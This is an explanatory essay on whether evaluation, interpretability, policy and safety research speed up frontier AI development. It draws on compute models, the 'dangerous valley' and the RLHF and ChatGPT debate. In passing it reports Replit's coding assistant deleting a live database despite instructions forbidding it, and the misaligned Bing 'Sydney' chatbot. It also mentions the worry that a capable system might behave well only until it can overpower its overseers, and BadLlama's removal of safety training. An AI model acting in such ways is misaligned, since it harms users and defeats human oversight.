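# Whether Any AI-Related Work Is Neutral on the Pace of AI Development

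## What it would mean for AI work to leave the pace of development unchanged

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. People in the field call both the systems and the companies "the frontier". Many other people work on AI without building it. They track its progress, test it, study how it works inside, or write rules for it. They often describe this work as "orthogonal to acceleration", meaning that it doesn't affect how fast AI advances, and some choose it for that reason. People disagree about whether any AI work has no effect on the pace of development, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they disagree about what "no effect" means.

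### Four kinds of work

Intelligence analysts gather public evidence on the state and direction of AI, such as how much computing power a new model took to train, how many chips a company owns, and how quickly test scores rise. The best-known group is Epoch AI, a non-profit whose director, Jaime Sevilla, set out its purpose in *What is Epoch?* (2025). It runs an "open-source intelligence program" on models, hardware and supercomputers, and writes for policy experts, journalists and AI developers. The clients listed on its *Funders* page include the EU AI Office and a British government department, but also OpenAI, Google DeepMind and an arm of the investment firm Sequoia.

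An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Companies use evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release, and most frontier companies have their own evaluation teams. Governments and independent groups also run them. One such group, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), published an assessment in 2026 of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. But Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported distrust of evaluators who have close ties to the industry and share its funders.

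Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained model and why it gives the outputs it does. A model consists of billions of numbers set by training rather than by hand, so even its makers cannot simply read off how it works. Teams at frontier companies and universities do most of this research. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, counts it as safety research, along with evaluation and alignment (the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend).

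Policy work covers the rules that governments and companies adopt. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, from a research centre on AI governance, describes frameworks that outsiders could use to check whether companies keep their safety commitments. Other policy researchers study the pace itself and openly take a position on it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes ways to slow the leading American companies. IFP, a think tank, proposes setting danger thresholds for automated AI research and encouraging any company that crosses one to move resources into safety or into spreading existing AI more widely.

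AI work other than building the systems themselves can seem neutral on the pace of development. Datasets, test results, explanations of a model's behaviour and draft compliance rules are not AI systems, and the people who produce them mostly have no wish to make AI arrive sooner.

### Measuring pace

The pace of development is how soon the most capable AI systems reach a given level of ability. Forecasters call the dates when this happens "timelines", and a speed-up is the number of days or weeks by which such a date moves earlier. A hospital that adopts an existing model does not change the pace, and neither does a trailing company that catches up with last year's best system, unless the leading companies speed up for fear of being overtaken.

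Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures delay in the same way, in months and separately for each level of ability. The separate measurement matters, because a piece of work could bring one level forward and push a later one back. In Gan's model a company divides its compute, meaning its chips and the data centres that run them, among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. Capability F then rises at the rate

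dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

where K is total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research becomes with the help of a model of ability F. The exponent ε sets how strongly speed responds to compute. At Gan's value of one half, halving the research share does not halve the pace; it leaves about 71 percent of it.

Gan's scenario covers the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to the formula, if capability research had one percent more compute throughout, that period would end slightly less than two days sooner. This figure indicates only the rough scale of the effect, because the exponent is an assumption and nobody has measured the real one at the frontier.

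### What "neutral" can mean

Under a strict definition, a neutral piece of work would leave every one of these dates unchanged. Nothing anyone does in or around the AI industry meets that standard. An evaluator takes up the time of an engineer who could have worked elsewhere, uses chips that could have run something else, and publishes results that a few people act on. Each of these shifts some date, if only by seconds, and so does a bakery selling lunch to an AI company's staff. A defender of neutrality can therefore hardly mean that the work has exactly zero effect, and showing that the effect isn't zero doesn't refute them. The defender might mean any of five other things.

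In one sense, work is neutral if it is not intended to speed up AI development. Epoch AI is the clearest case. It calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good for the world, and in the same answer it acknowledges that its projects "advance or slow down AI development" in different ways. These positions are consistent, because an organisation can be indifferent to a result it helps to bring about. Epoch AI says some of its projects may have advanced the state of the art, including research on the limits to building larger models and FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI commissioned.

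Someone might instead mean that the work does not directly help build models, since no company trains on it or copies it into its code. That is often true, but the work could still affect the pace of development indirectly. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 post by someone who had built a task for METR's test suite, argues that METR's best-known graph, which charts how long a task AI can complete, drew more investment into AI whether or not any company trained on the tests. The author infers this from how investors cite the graph, but cannot identify a particular sum invested because of it.

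A more modest claim is that the effect is negligible, meaning too small to detect. A two-day change would certainly be undetectable, since expert forecasts of the same milestone differ by years and nobody can observe the world in which the work never happened. But an effect can be undetectable partly because our ways of measuring it are poor. Many undetectable effects in the same direction can add up to months, and anyone who cares about the total has reason to care about each part of it.

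Work can also leave the pace unchanged if its effects in both directions cancel. Suppose a testing group finds a fault that delays a company's next model by two weeks, while the group's published methods speed up a rival's work by about as much. The effects would cancel exactly only by coincidence, but they could roughly cancel. Anyone who claims this should estimate both effects, though people who call their work neutral seldom give an estimate of either.

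Last, we may not know whether the work is likely to speed up or slow down development. A law that requires safety tests before release might delay models, or it might speed up development by reassuring investors who had feared a harsher law. If nobody can say which effect is larger, calling the law "neutral" means only that the direction of its net effect is unknown. Unlike when the effects balance, the net effect may be large, and more evidence could reveal its direction.

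Asking the people involved and looking at what they produce can settle whether AI work is neutral in intent or in direct contribution. The answers don't determine how the work affects the pace of development. The serious disagreements are about whether its effects on pace are negligible, whether they cancel out, and whether anyone can know if they speed up or slow down development.

### The inputs that outside work can change

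Work that builds no models can alter the pace only by altering something that model-building needs. Five inputs account for most of the routes that people have proposed:

- Money and compute. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in spending on scaling AI over five years. Anything that makes investors more confident or customers readier to pay adds to the flow, and anything that alarms them can reduce it.
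- Researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the making of a frontier model into engineering and research, and people trained in evaluation or analysis can often do one or the other. Staff who left Epoch AI founded both Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and Mechanize, a company that creates data for automating work.
- Ideas. A method, a diagnosis of a model's faults or a good set of test problems can help whoever reads it. An unintended gain in general ability from work done for another purpose is a capabilities externality. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a page of Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety, warns safety researchers to watch for it.
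- Perceived rivalry. Developers and states go faster, or take less care, when they believe that rivals are close, a pattern known as race dynamics. The AI Futures Project's estimates, which Gan uses, put the leading country four to eight months ahead, and give its rival about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Whoever publishes a different figure may change how much delay a government thinks it can afford.
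- Permission to deploy. Laws, companies' own release rules and public tolerance decide which models reach customers. A blocked release does not stop research, but it cuts off revenue that would have paid for more. Permission also matters more as the reward grows: David Krueger, in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, points out that companies gain little from deploying a badly aligned system and a great deal from deploying one that is mostly aligned.

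The same work can act on several of these at once. In Gan's model, the effect of safety research depends on where its compute comes from. Taking it from the share for customers leaves every capability's arrival date unchanged, while taking it from capability research slows the frontier. The first case is about as close to strict neutrality as a worked-out example gets, but it depends on two simplifications. Total compute in the model grows at a fixed rate, so lost sales never reduce the next year's supply of chips. The main comparison also leaves out capability gains from the safety research itself, which Gan treats separately.

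### Counterfactual effect, replaceability and crowding

The effect of a piece of work on the pace of development is counterfactual. It is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work, so showing that the work contributed to one of these inputs is not enough. Suppose an interpretability team finds a flaw in a training run, and the repair saves the company ten days. Without the team, the company's engineers would have found the flaw a little later and saved eight of the ten. The team's counterfactual effect is two days, although it could truthfully report saving ten. Much of the argument over interpretability is about this difference. One commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* wrote that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities, which could still be true even if interpretability papers have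 suggested several improvements.

Replaceability is the share of a contribution that others would have made soon anyway. In this example, it is eight days in ten, or 80 percent. People often cite high replaceability as a reason not to worry. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls that reasoning dangerous and says the harm is much greater than it appears. In the example, this could be because the engineers who no longer have to hunt for the flaw spend their time on something else. If that work also saves a few days, the total effect is more than two days.

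Each extra researcher adds less when many already work on the same problem, an effect called crowding. If progress grew with the square root of the number of researchers, as Gan assumes it does with compute, a field that grew from 100 researchers to 200 would move only 41 percent faster. A talented person who joins a crowded capability team may therefore have little effect on the pace of development, though they may have more if they bring a neglected idea.

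### Critch's argument that no field is safe in itself

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, the AI researcher Critch (2024) addressed people who want a technical field so clearly beneficial that they don't have to think about company ethics or geopolitics. He argued that no such field exists, not even alignment or technical safety. Whether an advance helps depends on who receives it and what they do with it.

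His examples are central to safety research. An AI that obeys its user will help a user who wants to build a dangerous AI, for instance by writing the code, as AIs were already routinely doing when he wrote. Interpretability tools help developers understand what they are building, and so build it faster. A truthful AI will also give truthful answers to someone with reckless plans.

Critch then wrote that safety and alignment advances "almost always shorten AI timelines". He argued that a company that can make an AI do what people want uses that ability almost at once to ship products sooner and give its own developers better tools. This mechanism is plausible, but he did not count cases, so "almost always" rests on his judgement from long observation of the field. The claim also doesn't specify how much timelines shorten, so an advance that shortened them by a few hours would satisfy it.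 It covers only technical work, which excludes policy and most intelligence analysis.

Critch did not consider shorter timelines bad in themselves. According to the compute overhang argument, powerful AI could be safer if it arrives earlier, because by a later date computing hardware may have accumulated that the new system could suddenly use. He was also pleased that OpenAI had released GPT-4 quickly, because the public could begin to come to grips with what was coming, though he acknowledged that he might be wrong.

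The most pointed reply in the comments concerned the definition of alignment. One reader wrote that if an obedient AI causes a disaster because the wrong people command it, then alignment succeeded and things went wrong anyway. On that definition, the greater danger may be that nobody can make an AI do what any human wants, in which case research on obedience is very likely helpful, even if it brings powerful AI forward. The reader thought Critch had presented a difference in beliefs about AI as a logical error. The objection has force against the claim that no field is reliably beneficial, but the reader concedes the point about pace by arguing that the work would be worth doing despite the acceleration.

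Other readers looked for exceptions. One proposed work that makes people take danger seriously, such as tests for hazardous abilities, or BadLlama, a project that stripped the safety training from a Meta model to show how easy this was. Another answered that such work helps because its results are public, and that a secretive company could use the same technique just to get around safeguards. That exchange rather supports Critch, since the value of the research depended on its audience. A third suggested research that aligns AI with human flourishing instead of making it obey whoever is using it. Critch shared the goal, but held that no one can tell whether a purely technical field serves it without some account of how businesses and governments will use the results.

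Some people who accept that safety work spills over into capabilities think the spillovers are small, while others think researchers can largely avoid them. Paul Christiano takes the first view in a passage that *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* quotes and argues against. He expects incidental gains from safety research to make up a small part of total progress. Hendrycks's textbook takes the second view and advises researchers to choose problems on which safety improves and general ability does not.

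## How more dependable AI raises demand, revenue and research speed

Safety research can speed up AI development without giving anyone a new idea for building models. If it makes an existing model more dependable, more people will pay to use the model, and its developer will have more money to build the next one. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, include this among four ways in which alignment work can speed up capabilities:

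- It makes current AI systems more useful, which brings in money and gives AI researchers better tools.
- It incidentally produces insights that help people build more capable models.
- Researchers who want to advance capabilities obtain funds meant for alignment, for instance by presenting their work as risk reduction.
- Talk about the dangers of AI persuades people that it will be powerful, so more of them want to build it.

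They suspect that the incidental insights add little, because many people already look for them on purpose. They also think talk of AI's potential power may have only a small effect, since the subject already gets plenty of attention. They don't discount the effect of usefulness in this way. The same techniques often make a system both safer and more useful, and a developer will use a less risky system in more situations.

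### From fewer failures to more compute

Unreliability limits what businesses do with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 cases in depth. When asked for their top priority in developing agents, 38 percent chose core technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more work, while 17 percent chose compliance and 3 percent chose governance. Many teams restricted their agents. For example, some agents that investigated software faults could write a report for an engineer but could not change the live system. According to a summary of the survey in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68 percent of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene.

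Such limits arise partly because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It will complete a ten-step task about 90 percent of the time, but a hundred-step task only about 37 percent of the time. If its success rate per step rises to 99.9 percent, it will complete the hundred-step task about 90 percent of the time. A small gain in dependability can therefore let a customer hand over a much longer task.

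The survey doesn't show how much more businesses would spend on AI if it were more reliable, since it covered people already working on agents. Recent history also suggests that AI sales can grow without much progress in reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measured whether agents behave the same way when they repeat a task, cope with small disturbances, know when they are likely to be wrong, and limit the damage when they fail. Overall reliability barely improved over 24 months of model releases, even as accuracy rose. In one failure, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. AI sales still grew enormously in those years, so greater ability must explain much of the growth.

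Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, because "businesses value trust and reliability". He has an interest in saying so, but he is also in a position to know what his customers ask for.

Revenue, in turn, affects how much compute a company can buy. Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, and that it had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute. That is almost twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company is plainly buying compute for sales it expects to make later. It had also raised $141 billion from investors and still had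 $131 billion in hand. An extra billion dollars of sales therefore probably matters less as cash than as evidence, for investors and suppliers, that demand will keep growing.

By a rough estimate from Gan's formula, if better reliability gave a leading company 5 percent more compute for capability research throughout Gan's 18-month scenario, the period would end a little under ten days sooner. Few individual safety projects could raise a frontier company's compute by close to 5 percent, and the effect would take time because the chips and data centres have to be built first.

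The effect is smaller still if the work would have happened anyway. Guest and colleagues point out that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems more useful, so a government or charity that pays for such work might only replace what the companies would have done themselves. If customers complain that a model invents facts, its developer will work on the problem whether or not an outside safety group does.

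### Dependable agents inside AI companies

An AI company can benefit from dependable agents without selling them, by using them to build its next model. Anthropic reports that delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems is speeding up its work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's production codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. Its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024.

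Other software companies seem to have adopted AI coding more slowly. In January 2026, Anthropic said AI wrote 70 to 90 percent of its code, and Fortune (2026) compared that with a figure of about 30 percent from Microsoft's chief executive. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Microsoft's figure was nine months old and AI coding had improved quickly since then. A study in *Science* found that AI wrote about 29 percent of the Python functions it examined from American programmers.

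Eight times as much code does not mean that research goes eight times as fast. Researchers still have to choose which experiments to run, and those experiments need compute, which more code does not supply. A count of code also measures only volume, and some of the new code may be worth little.

Dependability affects research speed mainly through the time people spend checking and repairing an agent's work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task takes an engineer eight hours by hand. If an agent does it, the engineer spends two hours checking the result and, one time in four, has to discard it and do the task by hand. The task then takes an average of four hours of the engineer's time. If the agent fails only one time in twenty, and the engineer trusts it enough to check for only one hour, the average falls to 1.4 hours. The engineer can then complete almost three times as many tasks,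 even though the agent has learned no new skill.

Trust also matters because an agent with access to a company's systems can do harm there. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour "could undermine that work" or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. Preventing such behaviour therefore also protects the speed of the company's research. Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 closely, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

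Companies list almost anything that might go wrong in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence of how much speed is at stake. The coding figures also combine Anthropic's gains from more dependable models with its gains from more able ones. But gains inside a company can come sooner than gains from sales, because the company doesn't have to wait for customers to pay or for new data centres. They can also continue when a regulator, or the company itself, keeps a model off the market.

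### The dangerous valley

Safety work can also determine whether a company releases a system. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", a range of safety levels at which a developer gains by releasing a system but society as a whole loses. Below that range, even a selfish developer would hold a system back, because it would lose too much from an accident. Above the range, a system is safe enough to do little harm.

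David Krueger makes the same argument in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, where he calls the valley the "ditch of danger". Guest and colleagues thank him for improving their understanding of the problem, so the two sources are not independent.

The valley exists because developers do not pay for all the harm their systems might do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a typical market failure because many of the potential harms fall on third parties. Insurance might not solve this. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

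In an illustrative case, a developer gains $1 billion by releasing a system and loses $10 billion if it causes an accident. If the probability of an accident is p, the developer's expected gain is 1 − 10p billion dollars, so it releases the system whenever the risk is below 10 percent. Society gains $2 billion from the release and loses $100 billion in an accident. Its expected gain is 2 − 100p billion dollars, so it should accept the release only if the risk is below 2 percent. The valley is the range between 2 and 10 percent, where the developer releases a system that society should reject.

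| Risk of an accident | Developer's expected gain from release | Does the developer release it? | Society's expected gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$1 billion | No | −$18 billion |
| 5% | +$0.5 billion | Yes | −$3 billion |
| 1% | +$0.9 billion | Yes | +$1 billion |

At a 20 percent risk, the system stays unreleased and society neither gains nor loses. Safety work that cuts the risk to 5 percent makes the system much safer but leads to a release that costs society $3 billion on average. Cutting the risk to 1 percent leads to a release worth $1 billion to society.

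The developer receives the same $1 billion from the release whether the risk is 1 percent or 5 percent, and that money can buy the same amount of compute for the next model. In this example, the safety work speeds up development equally whether the release is good or bad for society, so the size of a speed-up is a poor guide to whether the work behind it did harm.

If a court could make the developer bear $50 billion of the loss from an accident instead of $10 billion, the developer would release the system only if the risk were below 2 percent, and the valley would disappear. Guest and colleagues suggest licences, which would let a regulator block a release that the developer wanted.

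The argument also assumes that the risk was what held the developer back. A reckless company might release the system even at a 20 percent risk, because it underestimates the danger or fears that a rival will release first. Safety work that cuts the risk to 5 percent then saves society $15 billion on average without causing the release. Releases are also seldom all or nothing. The teams in the agent survey let their systems do a few harmless things first, and a developer that gradually loosens such limits may learn about a danger before it becomes a catastrophe. However, Guest and colleagues note that developers may misjudge the risk and enter the valley without knowing it.

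### Spending a safety gain on speed

In the valley example, the developer decides only whether to release a given system. It might instead respond to a safety improvement by building a more powerful and riskier system. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied this possibility in 2022 with their safety–performance tradeoff model. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of the model with Trager, explains how it works.

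The model starts from a curve that gives the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety, where more performance means less safety. A breakthrough in safety research moves the curve, so that a system with the same performance is less likely to cause a disaster. But the company may then choose higher performance. Suppose it used to accept a 10 percent risk, and the breakthrough halves the risk of every design. It could keep its old design and face a 5 percent risk, or switch to a more powerful design whose risk has fallen from 20 percent to 10. If it switches, its system performs better but is as likely to cause a disaster as the old one was before the breakthrough.

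Economists call this risk compensation. Seat belts may lead some people to drive faster, but the extra speed usually offsets only part of the added safety. Competition makes the problem worse in AI, because a company that turns down extra performance may lose to one that accepts it. In the model, competition can offset the entire safety gain.

A safety improvement certainly lowers risk if companies are already at a "performance boundary", where more performance would be prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety tend to be there already, so they wouldn't respond to the improvement by raising performance. More cautious companies still have room to raise performance, and a small safety improvement may tempt them to do so. Safety research may therefore do the most good among the most reckless companies. An improvement could even raise total risk, but only under restrictive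 assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

The model is about which systems companies build, so linking it to the pace of development takes a further step. If a company can meet its own safety standard with less effort, it can move people and compute to capabilities and reach the next level sooner. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models this choice, with developers who buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Developers keep safety high when doing so reduces performance only a little, even if they are close rivals, but close rivals put less into safety when it reduces performance a lot.

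A later model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), connects risk to pace more directly. Two companies choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster, and they can keep racing for ever only if that risk is low. If the model is right, research that lowers the shared risk could remove the companies' main reason to hold back.

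*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. This supports the assumption that competition changes how much risk people accept, but it does not show that they would take more risk after a safety breakthrough, as the tradeoff model requires. Theory also doesn't always predict that those who are behind will be reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology before catching up if the rivalry is only moderately hostile.

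### What safety measures cost

Many safety measures make AI slower to build or harder to sell. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, acknowledges that safer designs can be more expensive, slower or worse at reasoning. It cites as an exception models that write out their reasoning before answering, which perform better and are easier to oversee.

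AI companies lose sales when they refuse to allow some uses of their models. Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, as Nolan reports, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the military declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is fighting that decision in court, with mixed results so far, and warns investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. The company has some legal room to accept such losses because it is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

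Monitoring takes time, and Krueger expects companies to lose more speed by waiting for human approval as AI gets faster at research. Colleagues may take weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do next, while an AI system could act on it in milliseconds. A rule that people must approve each major step could therefore slow a company's research considerably, even if its alignment work had made its agents more productive.

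Testing delays releases, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company which waits may lose customers to less careful competitors. This limits how much the delay slows frontier development overall, because money from customers who switch to another frontier company still buys compute for a frontier model. The delay slows the overall pace more when the cautious company is well ahead of the others, or when customers wait rather than switch.

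Failures can also slow AI development by alarming the public. In 2023 Microsoft released a blatantly misaligned chatbot, also known as Sydney, for its Bing search engine. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have prevented the worst of the chatbot's behavior with existing methods, but that its failure to do so may have been good for the world because it made more people aware of the problem and did little harm. If they are right, safety work that removes visible failures also removes warnings that might have led to stricter rules. However, they do not show that the Bing episode slowed any developer down.

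### How much the commercial effect matters

Dan Hendrycks, the textbook author, accepts that safety has commercial value. People are more likely to deploy a system they regard as safe, so safety work could bring dangerous AI closer even if it made no model more capable. But he considers this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He also thinks the same worry would count against any public discussion of AI's dangers, since that might attract investment, and he does not think people should keep quiet for that reason.

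He is probably right that someone who spends all day trying to make models more capable typically speeds up development more than someone who does so by accident. But his test for capabilities externalities, which is whether research improves general abilities such as reasoning and planning, leaves out revenue. He gives the example of adversarial robustness research, which makes an image classifier harder to fool but tends to lower its accuracy on ordinary images, so it doesn't advance capabilities by his test. A bank might still pay more for the classifier that is harder to fool, and the developer could spend that money on building a better one.

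His reply is most convincing for research on dangers that customers have not yet encountered, such as work on detecting whether a model is seeking power, and less convincing for research on invented facts and botched tasks, which put customers off today. Even on those problems, replaceability limits how much outside researchers speed up development. An outside safety researcher is most likely to cause a large speed-up by solving a problem that customers care about and that companies would not soon have solved themselves. People who think this has already happened usually point to RLHF, the human-feedback training behind ChatGPT.

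## The case of human-feedback training and ChatGPT

RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI model towards outputs that people rate highly. Researchers concerned about AI safety applied it to language models at OpenAI, and the company used it to build ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 set off a rush of investment in AI. In January 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led much of the early work, argued online with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result. Both gave numerical estimates, which people often don't do when they argue about whether a safety project has sped up AI.

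### Learning a goal from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more. This works well when someone can write down the reward, as with the score in a video game. Nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg properly, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A crude formula may reward behaviour that nobody wants, and the paper connects this difficulty to the fear that advanced AI systems would pursue the wrong objectives.

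Their method learns the reward from human judgements. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a program playing a video game, and picked the clip they preferred. A second network, called the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that would predict these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If one clip scores two points higher than another, for instance, people should prefer it about 88 percent of the time. The program then trained on the reward model's scores, so people had to judge less than 1 percent of what it did. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

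Christiano expected simple RLHF to fail eventually. People cannot reliably judge actions whose consequences they don't understand, and a capable enough system might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. Possible remedies he considered included having AI systems help people judge and having two systems debate in front of a person. All of them required a model to learn from scarce and expensive human judgements, which most researchers he talked to before 2017 considered impractical. He worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 largely to show that this first step was possible, so that people could move on to the harder steps.

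The 2017 paper also gave a reason unrelated to safety, arguing that handling goals that are hard to specify would greatly expand what reinforcement learning could do. The researchers therefore knew from the beginning that the method might make AI more useful.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, built a team that completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left and refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. He left OpenAI in early 2021, while some of his colleagues were applying RLHF to GPT-3, the company's largest language model.

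GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, so it often failed to do what people asked. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it replied with three more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they turned it into a model called InstructGPT:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised training.
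2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model practised on further prompts to raise its score from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised version.

In 85 percent of comparisons, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. They even preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT invented information roughly half as often as GPT-3. The human-feedback training took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues concluded in March 2022, in a paper any rival company could read, that aligning existing models was a more cost-effective investment than training larger ones for the tasks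 OpenAI's customers wanted done.

OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT in much the same way, adding conversations in which trainers wrote both sides. It released the chatbot on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" and expected little from it. According to a press report quoted by Willison (2023), employees bet on how many users it would have in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

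Investors and rivals reacted quickly. By March, OpenAI had signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft, and *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) described a "gold rush" around language models. Google's managers worried that Microsoft's new chatbot might threaten their dominance in search, according to the encyclopaedia article *Sydney (Microsoft)*.

### The $10 billion estimate

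In January 2023 Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. He thought that RLHF had done little for AI companies' income so far, because other methods worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it anyway once it mattered more.

Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He attributed at least half of this to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work. The only other company he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

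Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had used only supervised training on good dialogues. He attributed its success to a format made for ordinary users, easy access, and the public's ignorance of how far language models had come since GPT-3. He thought people would have discovered that progress eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also objected that if every notable event in AI received credit on Habryka's scale, the total effect would far exceed the actual variation in investment.

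Habryka based his figure on a guess that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google. Perhaps half of that could vary from year to year, and half of the variation might depend on how well AI products did, which left $50–125 billion. It seemed reasonable to him to credit ChatGPT with $10 billion, or 8–20 percent of that amount, because it was by far the biggest AI product in years.

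Another participant thought the total was inflated. If a large technology company invested $50 billion in one year, with two dollars of equipment for each dollar of salary, it could employ about 55,000 people on AI at $300,000 each. The largest companies had only 100,000–200,000 employees in total. This participant guessed that the major companies would together invest closer to $50 billion. If Habryka was right about the $10 billion, a smaller total would make it a larger share and so imply a larger speed-up. But a smaller total would also make the $10 billion harder to believe.

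Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka defined investment, he was willing to accept an increase of 2–5 percent. They still disagreed about how that increase would affect when powerful AI arrives.

| Cause | Estimated speed-up | Whose estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5% more AI investment | 1–2 weeks | Christiano | The increase lasts; if it lasts only one year, less than a week |
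| The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | Christiano | Includes effects other than investment |
| The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | Habryka | The added money is aimed at general AI, and there is some chance of a much fiercer race |
| Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days | Christiano | It sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years |

Habryka's estimate is higher partly because he counted the money that ChatGPT attracted three to five times as heavily as average AI investment. He guessed that a dollar spent on applying AI speeds up the arrival of general AI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on trying to build it, and he expected more of this money to go towards building it. Multiplying Christiano's 1–2 weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka's estimate is also higher because he thought ChatGPT might have made the race much worse, and because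 he believed the extra investment would add to the total rather than displace other spending.

Both men called their numbers guesses, and neither built a detailed model. Gan's formula, which earlier gave a speed-up of about two days for each extra percent of compute over 18 months, would give roughly four to ten days for 2–5 percent. That is close to Christiano's 1–2 weeks but supports it only weakly, because the formula also rests on an assumed exponent and extra investment doesn't turn directly into research compute.

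Christiano's estimate for himself is at least arithmetically consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days. The estimate covers his part in early language-model training as well as RLHF. He thought the stronger case against people like him was that they had helped train language models at all.

### Would supervised training have been enough?

Ouyang and colleagues had tested something close to Christiano's claim. Their contractors preferred the full RLHF model to the version with only supervised training about 73 percent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two work nearly equally well. But that supervised model had only imitated answers written by people. OpenAI later used a better method for text-davinci-002, which also learned to imitate its own answers that graders had given the top score.

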